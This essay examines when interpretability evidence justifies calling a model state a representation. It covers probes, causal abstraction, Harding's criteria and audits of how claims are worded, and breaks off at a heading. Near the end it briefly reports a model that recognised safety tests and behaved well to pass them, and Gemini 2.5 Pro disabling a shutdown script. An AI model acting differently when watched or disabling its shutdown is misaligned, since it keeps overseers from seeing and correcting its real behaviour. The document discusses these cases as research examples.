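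The map can do this because it can act as an enormous lookup table that performs all of the algorithm's computation. Each input produces a different activation, so the table can list the value the algorithm's variable should have for each activation. After the swap, the table can return an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts, since such an activation is assumed to exist.

The experiments show that flexible maps can learn to do something similar. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the one about Mary and John, with language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the score was almost perfect even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps scored almost perfectly only on trained models, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability at the task.

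In a simpler task, a small network received two pairs of items and judged whether the items were equal in both pairs or in neither. The relevant variables seemed to fade by the third layer with linear maps, but seemed to be present in every layer with nonlinear maps. So even the finding about which layers contain a variable depended on the map.

This resembles Ramsey's pan-representationalism, in which nearly everything passes a test, so the test no longer distinguishes one mechanism from another. The cause is different, because firing pins really do respond to triggers, whereas here the researcher's map supplies the structure that the network seems to have. A closer comparison is a probe powerful enough to compute grammar on its own. As with probes, researchers can restrict the map, and an untrained network will then usually fail the test.

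It is not obvious which restriction is right. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable nonlinearly, but that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences clearly use nonlinear representations. However, a representation that looks nonlinear may turn out to be linear under a better label, as happened with Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

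A more practical safeguard is to test the map on new material. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but researchers may not be able to learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names, it scored low on another set. Wu and colleagues make the same complaint about another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who used a single pair of facts to train a direction that would change one fact into the other. Such a direction may only produce the one answer it was trained to produce.

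### When gender seems to control the verb

Restricting researchers to linear maps does not entirely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine taking an English model that makes verbs agree with their subjects and adding one neuron that registers whether the subject is masculine or feminine. Nothing later in the network uses this neuron's output, so the model behaves exactly as before.

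Suppose, with invented values, that the neuron's activation is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". The activation along the direction the model uses for grammatical number is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and the model writes "are" when this second value is positive. "The man next to the counter" then gives the pair (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). Patching from the second sentence into the first along the direction halfway between the neuron's direction and the number direction adds 2 to each value. This gives (0, 1), so the model writes "The man next to the counter are". It looks as if the subject's gender controls the number of the verb.

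The paper calls this a parasite feature. One direction separates the inputs by some property, another steers the output, and the researcher's map connects the two although the model does not. Unlike in the case Makelov and colleagues describe, the model uses the steering direction all the time, so checking for dormant directions would not expose the parasite feature. The paper also reports parasite features in networks trained on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. It concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network.

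This parasite is easy to catch because the unedited model writes "is" after both sentences. A parasite that involved the right property would be harder to catch. Suppose the model holds a second copy of the subject's number that no later layer reads. Such copies are plausible, since Solinsky and Pakhomov found more components that marked plural nouns than components that affected the verb. A map could join the unused copy to the direction that steers the verb, and patching along it would produce the verbs we expect. The researcher would correctly conclude that the model uses the subject's number but would misidentify the state that carries it.

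Excluding this requires tracing how the model itself connects the property to the output. The residual-stream result in GPT-2 is convincing because it rests on such a trace. Earlier work had identified the attention heads that write the signal about the order of the names and the later heads that read it. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream would most affect the reading heads, rather than searching for one that changed the answer. Patching along that direction removed 111.5 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, and almost all of the effect remained when they took out the part of the direction that should not matter.

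## Whether use and error amount to a representational role

The trace through GPT-2 shows which attention heads write the signal about the names and which later heads read it. But the current through a doorbell can be traced similarly, and the wire is still only a relay. Harding proposes tests of whether a state can misrepresent the input and whether that misrepresentation explains the system's mistakes, which such a trace does not show.

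### Harding's three criteria

Harding begins with a system that performs a task, D. A task is a finite set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. For verb agreement, the inputs are sentences that stop just before the verb, and the measure could simply be whether the model picks the right form. The property in question, Z, is a set of labels (here "singular" and "plural"), and each input s has a true label. The vehicle is the pattern of activations across the whole task:

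h(D) = {h(s) | s ∈ D}

This pattern represents Z if it meets three criteria.

- Information: the pattern carries information about Z.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform D.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation h(s) to misrepresent Z for some input s.

Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, because philosophers with different theories of content would specify them differently. Harding adds in a footnote that machine-learning researchers could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments. Because Harding stipulates the task, the criteria do not depend on whether a model's states mean anything independently of human interpretation. The drawback is that representation becomes relative to a task, so a pattern might represent grammatical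 number for the purpose of agreement but not for judging whether a film review is favourable.

### Ablate, modify and correct

A probe tests the information criterion. It succeeds if its average loss on new sentences is low enough, and the loss, measured in bits, puts a floor under the information in the activations:

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − average loss

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation. If half the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about grammatical number.

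The use criterion is harder to test, because a signal carries information only relative to some way of decoding it, and we do not know how the later layers decode a given signal. Harding uses probes in place of the later layers. These probes must be plausible substitutes. For instance, they might have to be linear, and no smaller probe of the same type should perform as well. Harding considers the full list of constraints an open problem.

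With these stand-ins, Harding defines three interventions.

| Intervention | Effect on the probes' reading of Z | Result that would support the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate | less certain | output gets worse |
| Modify | closer to a label the researcher chooses | output changes as predicted |
| Correct | closer to the true label | output gets better |

For "ablate", write a(h(s)) for the changed activation and g for a probe. Every successful stand-in must become less certain:

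H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

Here H is the uncertainty of the probe's answer. It is 0 bits if the probe gives one label a probability of 1, and 1 bit if the probe gives both labels 0.5. "Modify" means bringing the answer closer to a chosen label, and "correct" means doing this when the chosen label is the true one.

All three interventions must also leave the outputs of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. Harding illustrates the need for this control condition with the sentence "The man with the children [MASK] at us", where BERT should assign "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Suppose a researcher removes the information about number and BERT then assigns the two forms equal probability. This could be because BERT was using that information, but if the intervention also disrupted BERT's analysis of the sentence structure, the disruption might explain the result.

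The output must also change "in an expected way". If the model gave "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent, removing information about number should bring them closer to 50 per cent each. A shift to 99 per cent for "was" and 1 per cent for "were" could also be a worse prediction, but it would not suggest that the model had stopped distinguishing singular from plural.

Harding suggests building the control condition into the search for an intervention. Starting from the original activation h₀, the researcher changes it in small steps so as to reduce:

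loss = CE(target label, g_Z(h_k)) + Σ λ_Y CE(g_Y(h₀), g_Y(h_k))

CE is cross-entropy, h_k is the activation after k steps, and each λ_Y is the weight given to one other property. The first term moves the reading of number towards the target, while the others penalise changes in the readings of, say, tense or sentence structure. Nobody can control for every property, so Harding recommends controlling for those that appear in plausible rival explanations. Real experiments approximate these ideal interventions, and the support they give comes in degrees.

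### A worked case

In an invented example, a researcher tests a language model on 1,000 sentences, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones, in which the next word should be "is" or "are". The model chooses the right verb in 900 sentences. After the researcher removes the information about grammatical number from one layer, the model is right in 520. With a control removal of the same size instead, in directions unrelated to grammatical number, it is right in 890.

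A model that chose every verb at random would score about 500, and would score between 470 and 530 about 95% of the time. A score of 520 therefore suggests that the model has almost no information left for choosing the verb. The control removal lowered the score by only 10, so general damage explains little of the fall of 380. These results are good evidence for use, as long as probes for other properties still give their usual results and the model still puts nearly all its probability on "is" and "are".

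A model reduced to guessing would get about 50 of its 100 earlier failures right by luck, so only about 470 of the 520 correct answers would come from its 900 earlier successes. Harding therefore recommends testing for use on inputs where the model originally succeeded, and for misrepresentation on inputs where it failed.

For misrepresentation, the researcher compares the probe's readings with the model's verbs before any intervention.

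| | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads the right number | 890 | 60 |
| Probe reads the wrong number | 10 | 40 |

The top row adds up to 950, the probe's score, which supports the information claim. The 50 wrong readings make up 40 per cent of the failures but only about 1 per cent of the successes. This is consistent with the state being wrong and causing errors in the later layers. But a long, complicated sentence might also cause the probe and the model to fail for separate reasons.

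The researcher applies "correct" to the 40 failures with wrong readings, and the model then chooses the right verb in 30 of them. On Harding's definition, an activation misrepresents Z if and only if correcting it improves the output in an expected way, so these 30 activations misrepresented the subject's number. The right baseline for comparison is about 20 repairs, because an intervention that merely scrambled number would repair about that many of the 40 by chance. It would repair 30 or more only about once in a thousand tries, so the result is strong, though less impressive than "75 per cent repaired" suggests.

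In the 10 sentences that stayed wrong, the push may have been too weak, or the later layers may have relied on a second copy of the information. In the other 60 failures the probe read the right number, so they are no evidence of misrepresentation at this layer. Misrepresentation there explains at most 30 of the model's 100 mistakes. In the first version of the paper, Harding wrote that misrepresentation is precisely what explains a model's failure on a given input. In the revised version, Harding calls it one source of failure. This is easier to defend, since a model can represent the subject correctly and still go wrong later.

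In the 10 successes with wrong readings, the probe may have misread the layer, or the layer may have been wrong while the model found the right verb by another route. Harding grants that a misrepresentation doesn't always harm performance. But if we count only right and wrong verbs, correcting these 10 activations can't improve performance, so the definition can't count them as misrepresentations. A finer measure, such as the probability of the right verb, might show an improvement.

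### Looser versions of the error test

Harding's test needs real failures, so a researcher could not run it on a model that got all 1,000 verbs right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt the three criteria but test the third without needing such failures. They patch information about a property from an activation that contains it into one that doesn't. If this predictably makes the model more likely to mistake the input for one with the property, the property is misrepresentable. For example, one could patch the state for "The keys to the cabinet" into a run on "The key to the cabinet" and check whether the model writes "are".

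This version is easier to run but requires much less. Passing it shows that a researcher can induce a mistake, which the use criterion already nearly implies. It doesn't show that any of the model's own mistakes came from a false state. A gun's firing pin would pass, because pushing it with a rod would make the gun fire as if someone had pulled the trigger. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also drop Harding's caveat and write that a pattern meeting the criteria "can be called a *representation*".

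Harding also objects that swapping activations between inputs assumes the donor activation is correct. If the model tends to write "The keys to the cabinet is", the activation taken from that sentence may already misrepresent the subject. Explaining an error requires knowing what would have happened if the activation had been correct, but a swap shows only what happens with an activation from another input.

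Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, defines representation without an error condition. A part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Even this definition rules out some well-known claims. Earlier researchers had linked as many as 37 units of one image classifier to the concept "airplane", but they required an overlap of only 4 per cent between a unit's active region and the labelled part of the image. Removing units lowered accuracy on the relevant class by only about 8 per cent on average. Freiesleben takes this as evidence against the claim that single units represent human concepts.

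Ronge and colleagues adopted the published 2026 version of this definition as a working hypothesis for their study of coffee features. The definition has no error condition, so when the "coffee" feature fires on "coffin", that counts against the claim that the feature represents coffee. Under Harding's criteria, the firing could instead be a misrepresentation, and "correct" would test whether it is.

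Freiesleben says that the definition concerns scientific rather than mental representation, as when the letter m represents mass in Newton's theory. A physicist reads m as mass, so the letter has an interpreter. Ramsey's challenge is about states that have no interpreter, and a network could satisfy Freiesleben's definition without meeting that challenge.

### A tap that passes all three tests

Even Harding's stricter version may not meet the challenge, because an ordinary relay can satisfy it. Suppose the automatic tap from the earlier discussion of receptors has the task of running water when, and only when, hands are under it. The sensor's signal carries information about hands. If we replaced the signal with coin tosses, the tap would be wrong about half the time, so it uses that information. If a black glove reflects too little infrared light, the tap stays off. Overriding the signal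 makes the water run, so by Harding's definition the signal had misrepresented the basin as empty.

We can explain all this without representations. Hands reflect light, which closes a circuit that opens a valve, but gloves reflect less light. If passing the three tests makes the sensor's signal a representation, then thermostats have representations too, which is the pan-representationalism that Ramsey wanted to avoid. Morgan, who thinks simple receptors can represent, could accept that result. Someone who shares Ramsey's intuition about the tap must conclude that the tests leave something out.

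The test for error also presupposes a content, because the researcher has to decide which property an activation should represent before "correcting" it. Suppose that in each of the 40 misread failures, the nearest noun differs in number from the subject and the probe's reading matches the nearest noun. If the activation represents the nearest noun's number, it was accurate in all 40 cases and the "correction" made it inaccurate, even though the verbs would still improve. On this view, the fault lies in the later layers, which use the wrong noun.

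This does not make the test circular, because a proposed content can fail it. If someone suggested that the layer represents whether the sentence has an even number of words, correcting that reading should not fix any verbs. The control condition helps test closer alternatives, since it requires the researcher to change the reading of the subject's number without changing the reading of the nearest noun's. If no intervention can separate two properties, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of them the pattern represents. Researchers also have to propose the contents that the test compares.

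The best case for Harding's criteria is that they connect success and failure. Ramsey requires a state's content to be relevant to how the system uses the state. In the worked case, the verb tends to be right when the state matches the subject's number and wrong when it doesn't, and restoring the match often corrects the verb. Whether the state is high or low on a given run explains which verb the model writes, but to explain why that verb is correct, we also have to mention how the state compares with the subject. One could argue that playing this role is all there is to representing.

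A sceptic will reply that the tap is also right when its signal matches the presence of hands, and that a mismatch alone does not make the signal false. I think the sceptic is right about the tap, because a short causal account fully explains its behaviour. The language model may be different, because plural subjects such as "the keys", "the key and the lock", "they" and "the sheep in those fields" share no word that marks the plural. A purely causal account would have to list such phrases one by one, whereas the hypothesis that the state stands for a plural subject covers them all and predicts what will happen with new ones. But the figures in the worked case do not show that the state responds to such varied subjects, because they would look the same if every plural subject in the test ended in "s".

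### What would make the case stronger

Finding several consumers of the state would strengthen the case. If the state guides verbs, pronouns and answers about quantity, correcting it in the 30 repaired sentences should also correct the pronouns and answers. "Modify" allows a sharper test, because the hypothesis also predicts how the outputs of probes at later layers should change. If the model is writing in the past tense, for example, a push towards "plural" should make "were" more likely without changing the tense that probes decode at later layers. Several effects are not enough, since a branching wire can ring three bells without representing anything. The evidence is stronger if each consumer combines the state with different additional information, as the choice of "were" combines number with tense.

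Another approach is to look for use when the thing represented is absent. Many philosophers require that a state be able to occur without its object. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) gives the example of a mental state that represents a bagel, which must be able to occur when no bagel is present, as when someone imagines one. This requirement alone is too easy to satisfy, since a faulty tap sensor also fires with no hands in the basin. The absent object also has to matter to something useful the system is doing, such as planning.

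A language model can usually look back at earlier words, so a subject is rarely absent from its input. But in a sentence that begins "On the table there lay", the verb comes before its subject and has the same form for singular and plural subjects. A researcher could push the state towards "plural" at the word "lay" and see whether the model goes on to write "two keys" instead of "a key". If it did, the verb's form could not have passed the information along. The state would be guiding the sentence before any plural noun had appeared, so it would look more like a plan for a coming word than a response to an earlier one.

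Map-like structure would also help if the system exploits it. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, points out that a medium can gain dimensions of variation without gaining any operations sensitive to them. Williams and colleagues mention theories based on structural correspondence as an alternative to the information-based approaches that Harding discusses. Errors could be especially informative on such theories. Suppose a model's state for Lyon lies too close to its state for Paris. If the model uses these positions as a map, it should underestimate the distance from Lyon to Paris and overestimate the distance from Lyon to Marseille, and moving the point for Lyon should correct both answers. Facchin would still say that a set of receptors could do this. But a single misplaced point would explain a pattern of mistakes, which the signal from the tap never does.

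### Steering directions as instructions

Harding's criteria concern properties of the input. But when researchers steer a model, they are often interested in a state that shapes what the model does next, and such a state needn't carry information about the input. Ward calls these states directive, in contrast to descriptive states, which carry information about the world. Blueprints and intentions are directive representations. Ward argues that existing answers to Ramsey's challenge were designed for descriptive states and do not clearly apply to directive ones.

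What Ward calls a "trigger" only produces a behaviour, just as a receptor only responds to a condition. The heart's contractions reliably distribute oxygen, but they aren't instructions to distribute it. On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to some outcome and is decouplable from any particular behaviour. "Specific" means roughly that fine changes in the state produce fine changes in the outcome. Brain states that keep a person balanced contribute to throwing a ball, but also to almost everything else the person does, so they don't represent throwing. "Decouplable" means that the state could bring about the outcome in more than one way. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex may lead it to grasp an object with different fingers or along a different path, depending on the object and any obstacles. The state would be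 decouplable even if it had always produced the same movement, as long as it would have produced another one when needed.

Ward argues that a plain causal explanation is enough if a state always produces the same behaviour. But if the state produces whichever behaviour will reach the outcome, saying that it represents the outcome explains why the system succeeds in such varied conditions. The Watt governor, a device that regulates a steam engine, shows how Ward's view differs from Harding's test. The angle of its spinning arms carries information about the engine's speed, the governor uses that information, and a sticking arm would produce an error that we could correct. But the arms can open the valve in only one way, by moving a linkage, so Ward denies that they represent the valve's opening.

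Many demonstrations of steering do not show that a direction passes Ward's test. In an example that Ronge and colleagues repeat, Templeton and colleagues changed Claude's advice on reaching a nearby shop from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge" by forcing a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its highest normal value. A feature that was only a trigger for mentioning bridges would have the same effect.

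A better test would block the model's usual wording. Suppose adding a direction makes a model decline requests, usually with the words "I can't help with that". The researcher could set the probability of those words to zero. If the model then declined in other words, or began to comply and broke off, the direction would be causing refusal by whatever means were available. If the model answered the request, the direction had only been triggering a phrase. To test for specificity, the researcher could check whether small changes in how strongly the direction is added make the refusal slightly firmer or slightly broader.

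Ronge and colleagues found that steering in Llama 3.1 was sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context. On Ward's account, a directive representation should keep the outcome steady while the behaviour varies, so this sensitivity counts against treating such features as instructions. The evidence is not decisive, because researchers often push features far beyond their normal range, and a state might guide the model well at ordinary strengths but fail at extreme ones.

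The test is hard to apply to language models because almost any two outputs differ in some way. The number direction can lead to "are", "were" or "have". If these are three behaviours, the direction brings about agreement flexibly and may count as a representation, but if they are all one behaviour, choosing the plural form, it is a trigger. Ward discusses the same problem for the heart, since beating 80 times a minute and beating 90 times could be called different behaviours. One of Ward's replies is to let the purpose of the explanation decide which differences matter, but then whether a state represents would depend on what we want to explain. The other is to count two behaviours as different only if the consumer of the state treats them as different. This helps less with a language model, because its later layers treat nearly every pair of words differently.

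Ward accepts that the account would overturn many claims scientists make about motor commands and goals, and sees this as a strength. Readers who find it too strict can still use it to distinguish the finding that a direction produces certain words from the finding that it makes the model pursue a result. Steering papers tend to treat these as one finding.

### Stricter standards for belief

The relay objection is weakest when the claim concerns something like a belief, because a belief can affect behaviour in many ways. Herrmann and Levinstein compare their requirements with Harding's criteria. Their accuracy requirement corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and their use requirement corresponds to Harding's use criterion. They consider a separate misrepresentation criterion redundant, because a model that represents truth can misrepresent a claim by giving it the wrong truth value.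 Their other two requirements, coherence and uniformity, have no counterpart in Harding's list.

Coherence requires a model's representation of truth to respect logic and meaning. If the model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. A decoding method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" must also work for the two joined by "and". Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.

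The use requirement is also harder to test here than for grammar. If a researcher changes the number of "People" from plural to singular, the model should favour "is", which is easy to check. A belief has no such fixed effect. A model that aims to inform and a model that aims to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but they would say different things. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for changes that make sense given the content. Suppose a model advises someone to buy a record player for $50 instead of a similar one for $75. If a researcher pushes its state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false", it should recommend the $75 one "because it is cheaper".

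A result like that would go well beyond the evidence for the number direction. The same state should also affect answers about ages, distances and exam marks, and how it affects them should depend on the question. No single behaviour is tied to "75 is bigger than 50", so it would be hard to describe the state as a relay. Coherence would strengthen the case, because the state would have to change together with states whose contents are logically related to its own.

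Some of the stricter standards, however, do not concern the state's role in the model. Herrmann and Levinstein want a belief-like representation to be useful to researchers as well as to play the right role in the model, so they describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth differently for each topic and still use the results well. Its uniformity score would be low at first and would rise as researchers learned where to look, even if the model did not change.

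## How to word a report when no theory of content is agreed

Few studies run every test that would support a claim about representation, but all of them must describe their results. In February 2026 Joshi and colleagues published an audit of 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models, checking how well the wording fit the evidence. Readers could take 53.5 per cent of the claims to assert more than the paper's method can show.

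The audit places wording and methods on the same scale, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate its three rungs. Let h be the activation at some layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses a request and 0 if it complies.

- Association: does the activation predict refusal? If so, p(y | h) differs from p(y).
- Intervention: does changing the activation change how often the model refuses? If so, p(y | do(h := h′)) differs from p(y), where "do" means that the researcher sets the activation to h′ instead of waiting for it to occur.
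- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt, the model complied with a harmful request. Would it have refused that prompt if the activation had been h′?

Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next, stronger claim. For example, h might predict refusal only because an earlier layer causes both, and then changing h would have no effect on refusal.

The audit placed each claim on the ladder mainly by its wording. "Is decodable from" and "predicts" belong to the first rung, "mediates" and "causally affects" to the second, and "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "the circuit" to the third. The gap is the claim's rung minus the method's rung, or zero if the method's rung is at least as high. A claim to have found "the circuit" for a behaviour has a gap of one if it rests on patching, and a claim that a layer "encodes" a property has a gap of two if it rests on probing. One-rung gaps made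 up 41.1 per cent of the claims and two-rung gaps 12.4 per cent. Gaps were almost equally common in abstracts (53.3 per cent) and in the rest of the papers (52.9 per cent), so the need to be brief in an abstract does not explain them.

### How much weight the figure can bear

The main annotator was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, which read the papers, picked out the claims and assigned the rungs. People defined the rungs and reviewed the worked examples that guided the model. Of 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84 per cent needed no correction.

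Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same 186 claims from a fixed prompt. The share of claims classified as having a gap ranged from 34.4 to 65.6 per cent across the models. Opus 4.5's share was 41.9 per cent, well below its first result. Joshi and colleagues had decided in advance that agreement should exceed 0.6 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but agreement on the strength of the claims' wording reached only 0.56. They add that the models learned from much the same literature, so even their agreement could reflect a shared error.

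The scoring was also strict. Joshi and colleagues gave "may encode" the same rung as "encodes", because a policy-maker who skims an abstract may not notice the hedge. When they excused the 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional phrasing, the rate fell from 53.5 to 47.0 per cent. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the audit does show that wording often goes beyond what the method supports, since even the most lenient annotator found this in a third of the claims. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the rate as evidence that the field's findings are unreliable, and mention one paper with very strong wording whose results several groups have replicated.

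A second audit, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026), checked whether papers state the assumptions that their causal claims depend on. None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu chose by hand had a section on such assumptions. Eight wholly or partly relied on a score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, without saying what would make that score evidence for the proposed cause. Two people then coded 30 papers and again recorded no such section, but this larger sample adds little because they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which could hardly reveal a section in the body of a paper.

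Lin and Liu's coding also seems harsh in one case. They record Templeton and colleagues' study of Claude 3 Sonnet as stating no assumptions. Yet Templeton and colleagues name two hypotheses behind their method, superposition and the idea that models represent concepts as directions, and present the method as natural for someone who believes both. They do not state the assumption that matters most to Lin and Liu, that the autoencoder finds the model's own set of directions rather than one of many equally good sets.

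### The checklist and its trouble with "encodes"

Joshi and colleagues turned their framework into a checklist for authors. Some of its examples concern grammatical number, so it suits the imaginary researcher with the probe. If the probe's score of 950 out of 1,000 is the only result to report, the researcher might fill in the checklist like this.

1. Quantity measured: the accuracy of a linear probe for the subject's number on layer 8.
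2. Rung of the method: association.
3. Rung of the claim: intervention, if the draft says that the layer affects the verb.
4. Is the method's rung at least as high as the claim's? No, so the researcher must either add an intervention or weaken the claim.
5. Alternatives not ruled out: the probe may be reading the nearest noun.
6. Variations tried: different sentence templates and random seeds.
7. Scope: this model and English agreement, not other languages or tasks.

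The fourth step would catch many overstatements, but it may miss those that use the word "encodes". The checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim, whereas the audit's codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung. If a researcher with only probe evidence wrote "layer 8 encodes grammatical number", the sentence would pass the checklist, but the audit would have scored it as a two-rung gap.

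Interchange interventions are also classified inconsistently, as interventional in the codebook and as counterfactual in the checklist. The codebook puts "the circuit" on the top rung because the phrase implies that there is only one. Elsewhere, Joshi and colleagues say that moving from "a circuit" to "the circuit" is a failure to rule out alternatives, which can happen on any rung, rather than a mismatch of rungs.

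The entries would be easy to correct, but it is not obvious where "represents" should go. Pearl's top rung concerns single cases, while "layer 8 represents grammatical number" is a general claim. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable, but some are not hard to check in a neural network. A researcher can run a frozen model again on the same prompt with one activation changed and see what it would have done. It is harder to find out what the model would have done if it had represented the subject as singular, because we need to know which change to the activation amounts to representing it that way, and this is a question about content.

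### What the rungs do not grade

The ladder ranks evidence of a state's influence, but that evidence can't settle the state's content. Even if a direction reliably changes "are" to "is", it could have any of the three meanings discussed earlier.

Evidence of influence also leaves open whether the state represents anything. The position of a gun's firing pin predicts whether the gun fires, pushing the pin makes the gun fire, and on a given occasion the gun would not have fired if the pin had stayed still. Someone who agrees with Ramsey that the pin represents nothing must conclude that these three kinds of evidence, even together, are not enough to justify the word "represents".

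Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, come closer to supplying what is missing by distinguishing causal relevance from causal role. In one of their examples, briefly silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the region the bird recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so the immediate effect is a poor guide to what the region does. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation they think a component performs and to predict where and when an intervention should have effects, and what it should leave unchanged.

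This requires more of a study than another rung would, and it resembles Ramsey's demand for a job description. But a pump also has a precise causal role, so an author who has established a role must still explain why it is representational. Published checklists do not require that explanation. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose guidelines for each method, such as following a probe with an intervention or testing a patch on several sets of prompts. They warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and this warning applies especially to a checklist that never mentions content.

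### Whether to keep the word

An author could write "is decodable from" or "affects" instead of "represents". These terms need no theory of content, and a reader can check each sentence against an experiment. Joshi and colleagues cite a study of probes in a commercial product as an example of good wording, because its claims are about how well the probes perform, not what the model does internally.

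This policy is hard to follow. Tayebi Arasteh chose the careful word "recoverable" for the title of the study of medical claims, and wrote in the introduction that any claim that a model "encodes" evidence strength must be kept apart from lexical cues. The study found that the signal was largely lexical, yet the introduction later describes the grade as something the models' activations "encode". The policy also limits what an author who follows it perfectly can report. If a model writes the wrong verb because an earlier layer represented a plural subject as singular, the author can write that the state affected the verb, but not that the state was mistaken. An author who has tested for misrepresentation would have to leave out the most interesting result.

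The second policy is to keep the word "representation" and declare a technical meaning for it. Landau and Keren think the engineering sense of the word is well motivated and useful, and see a problem only when authors draw larger conclusions from it. The declaration can be short. Williams and colleagues make theirs in a footnote, where they mention that machine-learning researchers sometimes call any activation pattern a representation, and say that they will use the word only for states that encode information the system can exploit.

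A footnote defining words like "encodes" and "represented" can help, because their meaning is not fully settled even within the field. When Hu and colleagues separate information that is "merely represented" from information that later computations use, they mean by "represented" only that it is decodable. The audit's codebook puts the same word on the top rung. Both papers appeared in 2026 and aim to make the field's claims more careful, so if they use the word in opposite ways, a reader from outside the field has little chance of guessing which sense an author intends. Many researchers would still say the footnote is unnecessary because everyone in the field knows what "encodes" means. Joshi and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that authors often use it informally for "is decodable from". Neither audit asked readers what they took the papers to mean, so the harm from such verbs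 is plausible but has not been shown.

A declaration also has to be where readers will see it. Someone who reads only the abstract will miss a footnote on the fourth page. The simplest remedy is to use the plain verb in the abstract and save "represents" for the part of the paper that defines it.

A third policy follows Frances Egan and treats content as a gloss on the mathematics. The researcher describes what the layer computes, then adds that it helps to think of one direction as standing for a plural subject when explaining grammatical agreement. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that there need not be one true way to divide a network into parts, and that different divisions may suit different purposes, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. The gloss policy makes clear how much the label depends on the researcher, and it works well for grammar. It is less useful to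 a developer who has to act on a label such as "deception".

The last option is to name the theory of content that the claim assumes. This meets Landau and Keren's condition for using the word in its philosophical sense, and it lets readers who hold another theory work out what they should conclude instead. Similarly, Lin and Liu want authors who make causal assumptions to say how their conclusions change if an assumption fails. The objection is that few interpretability researchers or reviewers know these theories well, and an author could pick whichever gives the most impressive label. Readers might also come to doubt a sound experiment because they doubt the philosophy attached to it.

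An author can combine these policies, since they suit different parts of a paper. In the results, the author can use "is decodable from" and "affects", which keeps the results independent of any theory. An author who wants to go further can use the discussion to define "represents", name the theory the claim relies on, and mention any rival theory that would give the state a different content. This combination is an inference from the arguments for and against each policy, not an established standard.

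### Does the wording matter if the method works?

Some researchers would rather judge interpretability by what it achieves. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and others, explains why the company's interpretability team stopped aiming for a nearly complete account of how networks work. The team now tests its ideas on proxy tasks, whose measurable results should track progress towards a larger goal.

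Its main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for "evaluation awareness" from the activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little about what was going on inside the model. The vector did at least as well as features from sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent far more effort.

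Some studies need no claim about internal states. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been disabling a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Google DeepMind's team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

The steering example is different because the interpretation of its result depends on the vector's label. According to the post, a core difficulty in such work is verifying that the behaviour comes from awareness of the test and is not a side effect of the intervention. If subtracting the vector made the model behave worse in general, the 8 per cent would reflect that damage rather than how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. Even a team that leaves the philosophy aside has to find out whether the vector concerns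 tests or something that usually accompanies them.

In reply to the pragmatic view, Joshi and colleagues argue roughly that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail elsewhere. The post itself gives a good example, a lie detector that catches a model only when the model has written "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and still miss real deception. The two positions are close, since the post also accepts predicting the result of an intervention as a proxy task. An author who claims only that a method worked on a task can leave representation out of the report. But if the author expects the method to work on other models because of what a state represents, they still need to show what it represents, even on the pragmatic view.

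### From evidence to sentence

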